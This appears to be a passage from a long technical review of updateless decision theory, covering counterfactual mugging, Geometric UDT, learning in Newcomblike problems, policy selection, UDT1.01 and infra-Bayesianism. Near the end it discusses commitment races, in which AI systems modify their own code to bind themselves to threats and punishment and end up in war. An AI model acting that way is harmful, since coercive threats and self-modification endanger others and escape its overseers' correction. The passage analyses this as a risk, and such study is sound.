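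Demski argues that people are in the same position as this system, because they are still working out which starting beliefs to use, and so should revise them as they learn. He adds that people are uncertain about which starting beliefs they endorse, not just which ones they happen to have. This is convincing for the agent with the superstition about strangers' coins, because it can reject the superstition without using the result of Omega's toss.

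The argument needs a way to tell evidence about the right prior from evidence about the world. Otherwise an agent could take tails as a sign that the right prior favoured tails, and refuse like any updateful agent. Demski accepts that the right prior can't be the most accurate one, which would already include the result. He suggests regarding a toss as fair if it fits naturally into a series of tosses that seems to approach half heads and half tails, with no other pattern that the agent could exploit. An agent that has seen tails can then still say that the right prior gave heads a probability of 1/2. This works well for coins, but many idiosyncratic facts, such as whether lizards run the world, don't belong to an obvious series.

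### Bargaining between hypotheses

An agent that can't rule out Lizard World could still limit how much it gives up for it. Demski credits Scott Garrabrant and a writer known as Diffractor with the idea of treating the hypotheses in a prior as parties to a negotiation. In *Nash bargaining*, a standard method from game theory, each party has a fallback. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains this as the best outcome the party could get by working alone. The parties choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks. They don't maximise the sum because that might give everything to one party, while the product is zero if any party gains nothing.

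Demski uses this to show why someone might pay Omega a few times and then stop. Omega visits five times, using the same coin throughout, and the agent starts with $500. The two parties are the agent's heads self and its tails self, each with a fallback of $0.

| Payments | Heads self ends with | Tails self ends with | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | $5,450 | 4,200,000 |
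| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | $10,400 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | $15,350 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | $20,300 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | $25,250 | 0 |

The average rises by $4,950 with each payment, so UDT pays all five times and leaves the tails self with nothing. The product is largest after two payments.

This result depends on a fallback of $0, but the tails self could keep its $500 by refusing to pay. Compared with refusing, one payment gains the heads self $10,000 and costs the tails self $100, and further payments increase that loss. The heads self has nothing to offer in return, so bargaining alone doesn't justify paying in a single mugging. Demski acknowledges this, and has to imagine that the payments belong to some larger deal. The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma includes such a deal, because both selves gain if both pay.

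### Geometric UDT

About a year later, Demski developed this idea into a definite rule in *Geometric UDT*. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on. The fallback is πᵦ, the policy that an updateful agent would follow. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximises

Πᵢ [E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, πᵦ)]

where the symbol Πᵢ means the product over all the hypotheses, and E(u | Hᵢ, π) is the expected utility of following π if Hᵢ is true. Each bracket is the amount by which π improves on the updateful policy according to one hypothesis.

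In Demski's example, the makers of an AI system know that people value either puppies or rainbows, and the makers think the two are equally likely. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Making the wrong thing is worth nothing. The system will find out what people value within seconds of being switched on.

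The best policy depends on whether people also care about what the system would have made if their values had been different. Demski uses Diffractor's term "nosy neighbors" for hypotheses in which they do. Such concern is less strange than it may sound, because someone who cares about patterns in an abstract mathematical game already cares about things outside the physical world, and mathematics contains descriptions of worlds that don't exist. A predictor could produce the same effect by simulating what the system would have done in the other world, then creating or destroying puppies based on the result.

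| Policy | Expected value if only the actual world counts | Expected value if both worlds count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

If only the actual world counts, UDT makes whatever people value, and so behaves as though it had updated. If both worlds count, it always makes rainbows, even after learning that people value puppies.

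Geometric UDT avoids this. Its fallback is to make what people value, which is worth 90 if they value puppies and 100 if they value rainbows. Always making rainbows would lower the first figure to 0 and raise the second to 200, so one gain would be negative. No policy improves both figures, so the system can do no better than its fallback. It would depart from the fallback if each world were much better suited to making what the other world's people valued. For example, if making rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world were worth 300 on either hypothesis, the gains over the fallback would be 210 and 200, and the system would adopt that policy.

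The policy chosen by this bargaining also maximises expected utility under some prior, though usually not the agent's honest one. Demski calls this prior "fair" because an agent using it can't completely ignore any hypothesis. He thinks the method applies to uncertainty about the right prior as well as to uncertainty about values. A better decision-maker's starting beliefs might then be fairer than the agent's, even if they were no more accurate.

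A commenter objected that if both worlds count equally, making rainbows is the right answer, because rainbows are easier to make and there is no point in finding out which world is real. Demski agrees if even odds are the best description of what people want. If the odds instead express uncertainty about what people value, he prefers a policy that can't fail them completely. But if people turn out to value rainbows, this protection leaves Geometric UDT with only 100, when always making rainbows would have been worth 200.

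The formula also needs repair because, as another commenter noticed, two losses multiply to a positive number. A policy that left one hypothesis worse off by 50 and another by 40 would score 2,000, so the rule should exclude any policy that makes a hypothesis worse off than its fallback. Demski points out that two exactly opposed hypotheses also make the bargain fail. Whatever helps one hurts the other by the same amount, so the product can never exceed zero, even if some policy would help every other hypothesis. A very broad prior might contain an opposite for every hypothesis, in which case no policy could benefit them all. This is a serious problem because the difficulty with lizards came from broad priors in the first place. Demski suggests requiring agreement only from a large enough coalition of hypotheses.

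Geometric UDT handles some lizards better than others. An updateful agent on Earth picks up the $20 note, and leaving it there would make the Earth hypothesis $20 worse off, so the agent ignores lizards who reward people for leaving it. But an updateful agent also refuses Omega, so lizards who reward refusal already get what they want in the fallback. Paying Omega would gain $4,950 on the Earth hypothesis but lose R on the lizard hypothesis, and bargaining protects the lizards' claim, so the agent refuses.

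Even without lizards, the agent's answer to Omega depends on how it divides its prior into hypotheses. If one hypothesis covers both results of the toss, the agent expects to gain $4,950 by paying, so it pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying loses $100 under the tails hypothesis, so the agent refuses. Demski suggests giving more weight to more probable hypotheses, which makes the division matter less in general, but no weighting can turn the $100 loss into a gain.

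### Learning by trial

An agent might hope to avoid choosing a prior by learning from its rewards which behaviour works. Its success then depends on whether it learns the value of acts or of policies. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), study agents whose rewards depend on their policy as well as their acts. In their everyday example, a self-driving car prevents accidents by driving carefully, but other drivers cut in front of it more often once they know that cars of its type are always careful.

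The agents in their paper estimate how much reward each act will bring in each situation. They improve these estimates with experience and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. A policy is *ratifiable* if every act it might choose is the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent settles on a policy, and its estimates become accurate for that policy, the policy is ratifiable. Otherwise the agent would eventually notice that another act was better and move away from the policy.

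They apply this to a simple version of Newcomb's problem. Let x be the probability that the agent takes only the opaque box. Taking one box then has an expected reward of 10x, and taking both has an expected reward of 10x + 5. Whatever x is, taking both boxes looks better by 5. But the expected reward of the policy as a whole is

x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

which is highest when x is 1. An agent that always takes one box gets 10 each time. The learning agent can settle only on taking both boxes, and gets 5.

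The theorem has the same consequence for the mugging with a fresh coin each week. After tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, whatever the agent's policy is. Refusing is therefore the only ratifiable policy, and an agent that settles on it misses an average gain of $4,950 a week. Omega gives the agent the $10,000 after heads, when the agent has no decision to make, so the agent's estimate of the value of paying never includes that money.

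These agents may also never settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if small changes in policy have only small effects on the environment, but an agent may be unable to reach it. In *Death in Damascus*, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller does. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, and an agent that nearly always takes whichever act currently looks best can't settle on that policy. Bell and colleagues also prove that, in another problem with three acts, even agents that choose more randomly will, with probability one, never settle.

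An agent that keeps changing its mind may still end up taking each act a stable proportion of the time. Bell and colleagues consider an agent that nearly always takes the best-looking act in a problem with a single situation. They show that if the proportions become stable, all the acts the agent regularly takes must be equally good when taken every time. In Newcomb's problem, always taking one box brings 10 and always taking both brings 5, so the agent can't settle into a stable mix of the two.

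Some of these learners do find good policies. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy, for example, some learn to choose each move equally often, which is the best they can do. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) treats the earlier results as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. For simple Newcomb-like problems, it describes an agent that plans for the worst case across a set of possible environments instead of averaging over them with a single prior.

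Bell and colleagues also cite earlier work on learners that assign values to whole policies. Such a learner usually converges on the policy with the highest expected reward among those it considers, so it would learn to pay Omega if a new coin were flipped each week. But it has to try the policies many times to learn how well they perform, which is impossible in a problem the agent meets only once.

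## Planning ahead with limited computation

An agent that will meet a problem only once can't find the right policy by trial and error, so it has to work one out by thinking. But thinking takes time, and it can reveal the fact the agent needs to set aside.

### Learning a fact by computing it

When the counterfactual mugging uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, an agent that hasn't computed the digit can set aside Omega's announcement that it is odd and pay, as it would with the coin. If the agent had computed the digit before choosing its policy, it would have been certain the digit was odd and would have refused, just as if it had chosen its policy after seeing the coin land tails.

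*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of posts about adapting UDT to agents with limited computing power, argues that the agent should pay, even though the digit could not logically have been even. Someone who knows six digits of pi today would want their later self to keep paying in games about distant digits, even after learning more digits. Otherwise, improving at arithmetic would reduce the agent's winnings. Over a thousand games on different remote digits, an agent that couldn't compute any of them could expect to gain $4.95 million by paying. An agent that computed each digit first would always refuse and gain nothing.

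Extra computing power can also hinder cooperation. Suppose a simple agent will cooperate with a powerful one only if it can follow the powerful agent's reasoning. The powerful agent could simulate the simple one in full, find that it will defect, and defect as well. Both might have done better if the powerful agent had relied on a short argument for cooperating that the simple one could check.

There must be a limit to this, because hardly anyone would pay if Omega used the second digit of pi, which is 1. Diffractor would also keep the money in a game about one of the first few digits. A commenter thought the difficulty of the calculation was irrelevant, and the agent should ask whether Omega had done it before making its offer. An Omega that already knew the digit was odd could promise $10,000 if it were even, at no risk.

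We can check how much this matters by supposing that a dishonest Omega always asks for $100 and never pays anyone. If r is the probability that Omega is honest, paying has an expected value of r × $4,950 − (1 − r) × $100. This is positive when r is above about 2 per cent, so the agent needs very little trust in Omega at these stakes. It still has to decide which calculations to treat as unfinished.

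An agent with limited computation can't simply choose its policy as early as possible. If it chooses in the first moment of its existence, it won't have computed the trillionth digit of pi, but it also may not have worked out that $5,000 is more than $50.

### Letting an early stage choose the policy

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski proposed a compromise. The agent chooses a policy at an early stage of its thinking and carries it out at a later stage. The method uses a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes.

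A logical inductor works like a market in which small programs called traders buy and sell shares in statements. A share in "the trillionth digit of pi is odd" pays $1 if the algorithm later proves the statement, so its price serves as a probability. Traders that exploit a pattern in the market's mistakes make money, and their bets correct the prices. If no trader can find a pattern in remote digits of pi in the time available, the price of this share settles near 50 cents.

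Suppose the inductor will run for n steps before the agent acts. The agent chooses its policy after f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n. For example, if f(n) is log₂ n, an agent that will think for a million steps chooses its policy after about 20.

1. Run the inductor for f(n) steps.
2. Use its probabilities to estimate the value of each policy on a list. A policy here is a program that reads the inductor's final probabilities and returns an act.
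3. Choose the policy with the highest estimate, or occasionally one at random.
4. Run the inductor for all n steps and give the results to the chosen policy.

The early stage decides how to use later knowledge before it has that knowledge. If nobody is predicting the agent, the early stage can choose the policy "take whichever act looks best after n steps". In the mugging, it chooses "pay Omega" because the digit still looks like a fair coin after f(n) steps.

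The random choices let the agent learn about policies it would otherwise avoid. For example, an agent that can take either 5 units or 10 might wrongly believe that taking the 10 would leave it with −10. Without random choices, it might never take the 10 and so never discover its mistake.

Policy selection also works in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can think for longer than the predictor. Such an agent can work out exactly what the predictor did. If it acts on that knowledge, it takes both boxes, since its choice can't change what they contain. But even the weaker predictor can learn that the agent does this, and will leave the opaque box empty. Policy selection avoids this if f(n) is small enough for the predictor to work out which policy the agent chooses. The early stage then chooses to take one box, the predictor foresees this, and the agent receives $1 million.

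In another of Demski's cases, someone builds an agent to plant flowers and switches it on only after checking that it will plant them. Planting is somewhat bad for the agent, but not as bad as never existing. If the early stage doesn't yet know that the agent exists, it will choose to plant. But if the agent's starting axioms already describe the agent, no stage is early enough, because even the earliest stage can infer that the creator switched the agent on.

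Policy selection seems to fail in a puzzle called Troll Bridge. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent chooses at random.

| What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|
| Stays where it is | 5 |
| Crosses on purpose | 10 |
| Crosses during a random choice | 0 |

The agent should cross on purpose, but Demski sketches a proof that it will eventually refuse. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing gives 0. It would then cross only by making a random choice. In that case the troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would give 0. The agent can follow this argument itself, so it can prove that *if* it can prove that crossing gives 0, then crossing gives 0. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove this conditional can also prove its conclusion. The agent therefore concludes that crossing gives 0 and does not cross.

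Choosing the policy earlier only delays the problem, because if f(n) keeps growing, the early stage will eventually have time to find the proof. But Demski hadn't checked every step of the argument. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted it in a comment, and Demski agreed that someone should examine it more thoroughly.

Demski's method doesn't determine which f(n) to use. If f(n) grows more slowly, the agent will pay in muggings on easier digits, but it will take longer to reach sensible policies. Richard Ngo suggested adding an even earlier stage to decide how the stage at f(n) should choose. Martín Soto answered that he and his collaborators had tried something similar. They found that extra stages gave more protection against unwanted facts, but the earliest stage also made more foolish decisions. He thinks no general solution is possible, because an agent would already have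 to know which information it wanted to use. Demski would rather look for a method that respects people's intuitions about what to set aside.

### The size of a complete policy

Dai's UDT1.1 requires an agent to compare every possible policy, which quickly becomes impossible as the number of observations grows. Suppose the agent makes ten yes-or-no observations and then chooses between two acts. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of observations, and a policy specifies an act for each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ deterministic policies.

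| Yes-or-no observations | Situations | Policies with two acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

If |O| is the number of possible observations at each of n steps and |A| is the number of acts available at the end, the number of policies is

|A|^(|O|ⁿ)

The number of policies is even larger if the agent also acts after each earlier observation. With ten observations, it then has to choose an act in 2,046 situations, which gives 2^2046 policies. An updateful agent that has already made its observations only has to compare two acts.

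Even storing one policy can be difficult. In *Universal Planning*, Ginsberg objected to an older AI proposal in which a system would look up its current situation in a table of prepared responses. He argued that, even ignoring the computation needed to work out the responses, the table generally has to grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain. For example, a table covering every combination of thirty yes-or-no observations would have more than a billion entries.

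Diffractor points out that for any policy, there is a conceivable world that goes well only if the agent follows exactly that policy. So whatever search method an agent uses, it might miss the only good policy if it leaves any out to save time. To do better, the agent has to assume that its world has a simpler structure.

These numbers also show how much an updateless agent needs to know, because its prior has to cover what would happen under every policy. Diffractor complains that theorists usually include this information in the problem description without explaining where it came from.

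### Plannable and unplanned observations

An agent can't avoid the difficulty by planning for everything it might learn, because making the plan involves learning things too. Diffractor defines an observation as any data that affect what the agent does. An observation is *plannable* if the agent can list a response to it beforehand, as in "if the coin lands tails, pay". It is *unplanned* if the agent reacts to it without having listed a response, either because it couldn't or because it didn't.

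An agent usually doesn't plan how to respond to the results of its own calculations. In the mugging, the agent calculates that paying is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing, so it adopts the policy of paying. If refusing had come out higher, it would have adopted the policy of refusing, so the agent is responding to the figures. But its policy lists responses to coin tosses and offers, and doesn't include the instruction "if paying comes out at $4,950, pay".

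The agent could add such instructions, but its table would grow very fast. Suppose it records an estimate at each of the ten steps, rounded to one of ten levels. Each step can then turn out in 20 ways instead of 2, so the table grows from 1,024 entries to 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion. To fill in the new entries sensibly, the agent has to calculate the consequences of each. The table won't have instructions for the results of those calculations either, so the agent can never finish it.

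Whether an agent can plan for an observation therefore depends on the agent as well as the fact observed. Someone who knows the rules of Omega's game can plan for tails, but the trader who had never heard of predictors had no plan for any part of the offer.

Diffractor proposes a more modest standard for agents that can't plan for everything. In any plannable situation, an agent should do at least as well as if it had committed to a response beforehand and ignored all its unplanned information, because an agent that does worse would have been better off without its ability to think.

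### When to wait and when to commit

An agent can gain a lot by waiting for information it hasn't planned for. Suppose the world is equally likely to be in state A or state B, and the agent has two possible acts. One earns 10 in state A, the other earns 10 in state B, and each earns nothing otherwise. An agent that commits to either act now earns 5 on average, while an agent that learns the state first can take the matching act and earn 10 every time.

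This is an example of a general inequality. If x is the state, y is the act and f(x, y) is the result, then

max over y of E[f(x, y)] ≤ E[max over y of f(x, y)]

The left side is the value of choosing one act in advance, and the right side is the value of choosing after learning x. An agent that can foresee both states can also earn 10 by planning an act for each. An agent that hasn't thought of the states, or hasn't done the calculation that distinguishes them, can earn 10 only by waiting to learn x.

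The inequality assumes that the agent's plan doesn't affect which state comes about or what each act earns. Committing early can be better if someone else responds to the commitment. Suppose a rival pays a bonus of 6 to anyone who visibly commits to the first act now, and can't predict what an uncommitted agent will do. Committing then earns 5 + 6 = 11 on average, while waiting still earns 10.

Committing is also better if the later self is likely to make mistakes. If that self identifies the state correctly with probability c, waiting earns 10c. Assuming the rival offers no bonus, waiting is better than committing to a single act only when c is above 1/2.

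Under certain assumptions, a logical inductor learns to expect that thinking longer before a decision is better. Of these assumptions, Diffractor most doubts that committing to an act now is never worth more than the value the agent expects to assign to that act later if it waits. This assumption fails with the rival, because the first act is worth 11 if the agent commits to it now but will be worth only 5 on average if the agent waits.

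### UDT1.01

Diffractor's rule, UDT1.01, is meant to let an agent benefit from waiting without giving up the advantages of early commitment. The agent starts with an estimate of how often it takes each act in each situation. For each act available in its present situation, it then works out how taking that act slightly more often would change its overall expected utility, and it takes the act that would increase it most.

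Diffractor illustrates this way of choosing with a game in which an agent can accept 0.5 units or fight a monster. It gets 1 for fighting an unprepared monster and 0 for fighting a prepared one. The monster is prepared with the same probability p that the agent will fight, so the agent's expected utility is

(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

The expected reward is highest, at 0.5625, when the probability p of fighting is 1/4. An agent that expects to fight less than a quarter of the time does better by fighting slightly more, so it fights. If it expects to fight more than that, it takes the safe reward. As the agent learns to predict itself over many rounds, its estimate should stay near 1/4, so it fights about a quarter of the time.

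In full, the rule has four terms, which draw on the beliefs of different selves.

| Term | What it covers | Whose beliefs the agent uses |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Effects on what happens next | Its present self's |
| Retrocausal | Effects on its past, because someone predicted what it would do | Those of the past self that expected the decision to affect it |
| Acausal | Effects on histories that didn't come about, because someone considered what it would do in this one | Those of its latest self that didn't yet know which history it was in |
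| Correction | Mistakes by the later self that an earlier self could foresee, such as overlooking the power of early commitments | That earlier self's |

The counterfactual mugging involves an acausal effect, because what the agent would do after tails determines what it gets after heads. The XOR Blackmail problem involves a retrocausal effect. In it, a house has a 1 per cent chance of having termites, which would cost $10,000 to remove. A predictor sends the owner a letter asking for $100 if either the house has termites or the owner will pay on receiving the letter, but not both.

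An owner whose policy is to pay gets the letter 99 per cent of the time and expects to lose $99 in payments and $100 on termites. An owner who refuses gets the letter only if there are termites, and expects to lose only the $100. Paying makes the letter more likely to arrive but has no effect on the termites. The predictor acts on a forecast, so no influence travels backwards in time.

Diffractor has the agent use the beliefs of its latest past self that could still have made a useful commitment, and reaches this choice by ruling out the other selves. The agent can't use its future beliefs because it doesn't have them yet. The beliefs of a self in another history may be impossible to work out, and there may be no fact about what someone would believe if the digits of pi were different. That self also couldn't have bound the agent. A past self that already knew the result would no longer care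 about the alternative, and a much earlier self would have preferred to wait until it was better informed.

Suppose the agent knew the rules of Omega's game before the toss. Given its beliefs at that time, paying after tails gains $5,000 and costs $50 on average, so UDT1.01 recommends paying.

The rule also allows for unforeseen emergencies. Suppose the agent finds after tails that it needs its last $100 for medicine, and paying would do harm worth $20,000. At even odds, that harm counts for $10,000 against paying, more than the $5,000 in favour. Under UDT1.01, the agent should then keep the money, even though the original plan contained no exception for medicine. Diffractor wants promises to work this way, so that a promise made with moderate stakes in mind needn't bind an agent when the stakes turn out much higher.

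### What Diffractor claims for the rule

Diffractor's optimality claim is about agents that, in each situation they can plan for, run some algorithm on the information they didn't plan for. It says that if such an agent replaces a small part of its behaviour in one situation with another algorithm, no replacement will do better than UDT1.01 by the agent's own estimates. An agent already running UDT1.01 everywhere therefore can't expect to gain from a small change in any one situation.

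An agent that cannot gain by changing its behaviour in any single situation might still gain by changing it in several at once. The choice between $10 and $20, which Dai's first version of UDT got wrong, is an example. If the agent takes $10 after both heads and tails, taking $20 slightly more often after heads only creates mismatches. It has to change both choices to reach the better policy.

The claim also rests on assumptions that Diffractor calls "concerningly strong". Diffractor planned ten posts, including one to present an algorithm. As of December 2025, the series index listed five, and the algorithm post wasn't among them.

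The rule does reduce the information the agent needs. Diffractor assumes that environments are *locally affine*, which means that if the agent takes an act more often in one situation, the effect on the probability of any observation doesn't depend on what the agent does in other situations. The agent then only needs to know how each act in each situation affects every other situation, which takes about |A| × |O|²ⁿ numbers. With two acts and ten yes-or-no observations, this is about 2.1 million.

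UDT1.01 reduces this to about |A| × |O|ⁿ numbers, or 2,048 in the same example, because each past self needs to estimate only how later acts will affect its own prospects. For example, a person can judge that she is generally better off being someone who keeps secrets, without working out who will confide in her as a result. The total still grows exponentially, reaching about 2.2 trillion with forty observations. An agent could reduce it further by grouping similar situations, but Diffractor hasn't found a principled way to do so.

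An early self with foolish beliefs could still control the agent indefinitely if it thought all the agent's later acts affected it. For example, the early self might expect lizards to reward silly behaviour every day of the agent's life. Diffractor measures the *influence* of a later act by how much it changes the probability of an event in another situation. If changing the act raises that probability by 3 percentage points, the influence is 0.03.

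As a rough guide, an agent attends mainly to its present circumstances if the probability of reaching them is greater than its influence on the start of its life. Diffractor wants to limit the total influence, so that the agent defers to its earliest beliefs less and less often. This would help with the lizards, but Demski's imaginary critic could make the same objection to it as to any other limit on the links between worlds.

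### Questions for an earlier self

UDT1.01 requires an agent to know what its earlier selves believed, sometimes about matters they never considered. When the trader last didn't know how the coin fell, she had never heard of Omega. To use the rule, she needs a way to work out how that earlier self would have answered questions about the game.

Diffractor tried to use logical inductors for this and found that ordinary ones don't work. At any time, such an inductor prices only a limited list of statements, while the agent may have exponentially many questions about what would happen if it acted differently. The inductor also can't compute one price in isolation, because traders may base their bets on the price of any other statement. To keep traders within their budgets, it would have to add up their bets on every question that might arise.

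Diffractor's partial solution sorts statements by length into infinitely many levels. A trader starts at the lowest level, bets on the statements there, and carries some of its remaining money up to the next level. Its bets on each level can depend only on prices at that level and those below. The inductor can therefore compute any day's price for a statement by working through a finite number of levels, even long after that day. An agent can use this to reconstruct what an earlier stage would have believed about a question that nobody had asked.

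The earlier self needs some time to consider a new question, but with enough time it would compute the digit of pi. Diffractor proposes limiting the time in proportion to the length of the question. A trillion has 13 digits and a quadrillion has 16, so a question about a much more distant digit of pi is only slightly longer and gives the earlier self only slightly more time. That is far too little to compute the digit, so the agent pays.

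Under this rule, the agent sometimes refuses to pay. If Omega asks about a sequence with 0 in every even position and 1 in every odd one, the agent refuses because it knows the answer almost as soon as it understands the question. It also refuses if Omega names a distant digit of pi by saying "one plus one plus one" for several months, since the agent can compute the digit while Omega is talking.

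The time limit improves on Demski's unspecified f(n) because it gives a reason for treating easy and hard calculations differently. It also seems fair to the trader, who needs time to understand the offer before she can evaluate it. But it makes the agent's decision depend, oddly, on whether Omega says "a trillion" or counts up to it.

Sorting statements by length causes another problem. In an ordinary logical inductor, a trader can make money if the agent's current expected utility differs from the average of what it expects to believe later. Such trades help keep the agent's beliefs consistent over time. Under the new rule, a trader betting on the current estimate can't always use the prices of statements about later estimates, because those statements are longer. Diffractor had relied on these trades to argue that an agent would want to adopt UDT1.01, and hasn't found a way to repair the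 argument.

The method also doesn't keep influence small. A trader can push a price to an extreme with a tiny bet if few others are betting on the same statement. Market prices might therefore imply that many remote decisions greatly affect the agent's early self, even though no trader has risked much money on those claims. Diffractor suggests using auctions, in which a trader would have to put up a large sum to claim that a decision mattered, but hasn't worked out the details.

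Beliefs about extremely long statements will also be unreliable, because traders that save money for the highest floors can rarely afford to bet. Diffractor concludes that the agent's distant future selves should mostly ignore its earliest selves and consult more recent ones.

### The infra-Bayesian update

In *Infra-Bayesianism*, Vanessa Kosoy's theory of learning and decision-making, an agent that updates on an observation retains information about the histories the observation rules out. It retains enough to stay dynamically consistent.

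An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of possible environments and evaluates each policy by its expected utility in the worst of them. Suppose the agent has now observed a history h. For each environment, it keeps:

- λ, the probability of reaching h in the first place
- a description of what happens after h
- b, the part of its expected utility that comes from not reaching h

The value b is P(not h) × E(U | not h), where U is utility. The agent evaluates an act by

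λ × E(U | h, act) + b

and again considers the worst environment. An ordinary updateful agent in effect sets λ to 1 and b to 0.

We can represent the counterfactual mugging with two environments. In the first, Omega predicts that the agent will pay after tails, so it gives the agent $10,000 after heads. In the second, Omega predicts that the agent will refuse, so it gives nothing. If the agent acts against the prediction in either environment, we add an imaginary reward so large that this case can never be the worst. The agent therefore evaluates each act in the environment where Omega correctly predicted that act.

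In both environments λ is 1/2. The value of b is 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000 if Omega predicted payment, and 0 if it predicted refusal.

| Act after tails | If Omega predicted payment | If Omega predicted refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.5 × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950 | Enormous | $4,950 |
| Refuse | Enormous | $0 | $0 |

The agent pays after seeing tails, and it calculates the same $4,950 that it expected before the toss. It is therefore fairly easy to prove that the agent never wants to bind its later self to a different choice. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism basically solves problems like this and Newcomb's problem, for which theorists had invented UDT without fully formalising it.

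UDT1.01 uses the same idea. Its retrocausal term depends on how acts affect the probability of reaching the present situation, and its acausal term depends on what happens if the agent doesn't reach that situation. To find λ and b exactly, an infra-Bayesian agent needs to know its policy in the histories where h doesn't happen, but not what it will do after h. Diffractor saves computation by having the agent's earlier selves estimate these effects without tracing them through every history.

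Kosoy also thinks infra-Bayesianism can help agents that are too small to hold an exact model of their world. But the update doesn't provide a value of b for a game that the agent's environments don't cover. The trader could use the update to keep counting the value of heads after learning tails, but she would first have to add Omega to her set of environments and estimate what would have happened before the toss.

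### Bounded inductive rationality

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, describes an agent that handles logical uncertainty without choosing its policy from an earlier state of knowledge. The agent faces a long series of decisions and can't do all the calculations relevant to them. It considers hypotheses that each recommend an act and predict its reward. Roughly, it must keep testing every hypothesis that it can compute efficiently, and follow those whose recommended acts deliver the high rewards predicted.

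Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between 40 cents and a bet that pays $1 if some remote digit of pi is even. A hypothesis that always recommends the bet and predicts a reward of 90 cents will prove too optimistic when tested. One that predicts nearly 50 cents will hold up on average, so the agent learns to take the bet. More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents learn to value lotteries at their expected reward, whether the lotteries are truly random or only look random because the agent can't compute the results.

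This doesn't make the agent updateless. Suppose Omega repeats the mugging with a new digit each time. If the agent decides only after learning that the digit is odd, it should learn to refuse to pay, like the learners that Bell and colleagues studied. If it can instead commit before each digit is known, and its reward covers the whole round, it should learn to commit to paying, for an average gain of $4,950 per round.

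## Whether openness to new facts invites exploitation

An agent may learn a new fact because an opponent wants it to. Anyone who can bring the right possibility to an open-minded agent's attention has some control over what it does. A closed-minded agent doesn't have this weakness, but it also keeps its policy when the new possibility is real and important.

### Racing to commit

An agent that fears manipulation has a reason to fix its policy before it learns much about its opponents. In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that agents can therefore end up in a *commitment race*, in which each tries to commit before the others, sometimes with disastrous results.

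Kokotajlo's argument is about agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their acts and don't care how their present options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if giving in is less bad for it than the threatened harm, even if the threatener made the threat only because he expected the agent to give in. It also threatens others when it expects them to yield. Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies and cowards. Reputation usually restrains them, since a child who hands over his lunch money once may have to do so every day. But when the stakes are high or reputation matters little, whoever commits first can largely dictate what the other does.

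An agent commits first, in the relevant sense, if it commits before learning of its opponent's commitment, whichever was made earlier. It can learn of that commitment just by thinking, since working out what its opponent will demand puts it in much the same position as hearing the demand. It may therefore want to commit before it has thought very hard. Becoming updateless is a quick way to do so because, like a blanket commitment, it settles many later choices at once.

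Committing this early is dangerous because the agent still understands little. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory, then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, which is the split that maximises the product of the parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When they meet years later, they go to war.

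For example, suppose the two systems must divide 10 units of a resource and get nothing unless they agree. System A could use all 10 units, but system B could use only 6. The Nash solution gives each of them 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 6.25 and B 3.75, so each gets 62.5 per cent of the most it could use. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they demand a total of 11.25 units, and each regards the other's demand as exploitative.

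Kokotajlo argues that even sensible agents who see this coming may not wait, because each gains by committing before the rest, although all would benefit from learning more first. People seldom make devastating threats, but he argues that this may not hold for AI systems, which could bind themselves much more firmly by changing their own code and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless, and he was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself. He wasn't certain that commitment races would be a serious problem, but thought the stakes justified much more work on them.

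A commenter on his essay pointed out that a commitment has no influence on someone who doesn't know about it. In Chicken, a driver can wear a blindfold so that his opponent gains nothing by throwing away her steering wheel. This helps if she knows about the blindfold in time. If each driver wrongly expects the other to be watching, both may throw away their wheels and crash. A blindfold also doesn't help a driver who has already worked out his opponent's commitment by thinking.

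### Losing by learning

Macé and colleagues define the risk that open-minded agents run. An agent is *exploitable by awareness growth* if its way of choosing policies allows the following to happen, for some prior and some type of opponent:

1. That type of opponent does best by making the agent aware of something new.
2. Against that type, the policies the agent now thinks best do worse than the policies it thought best before.

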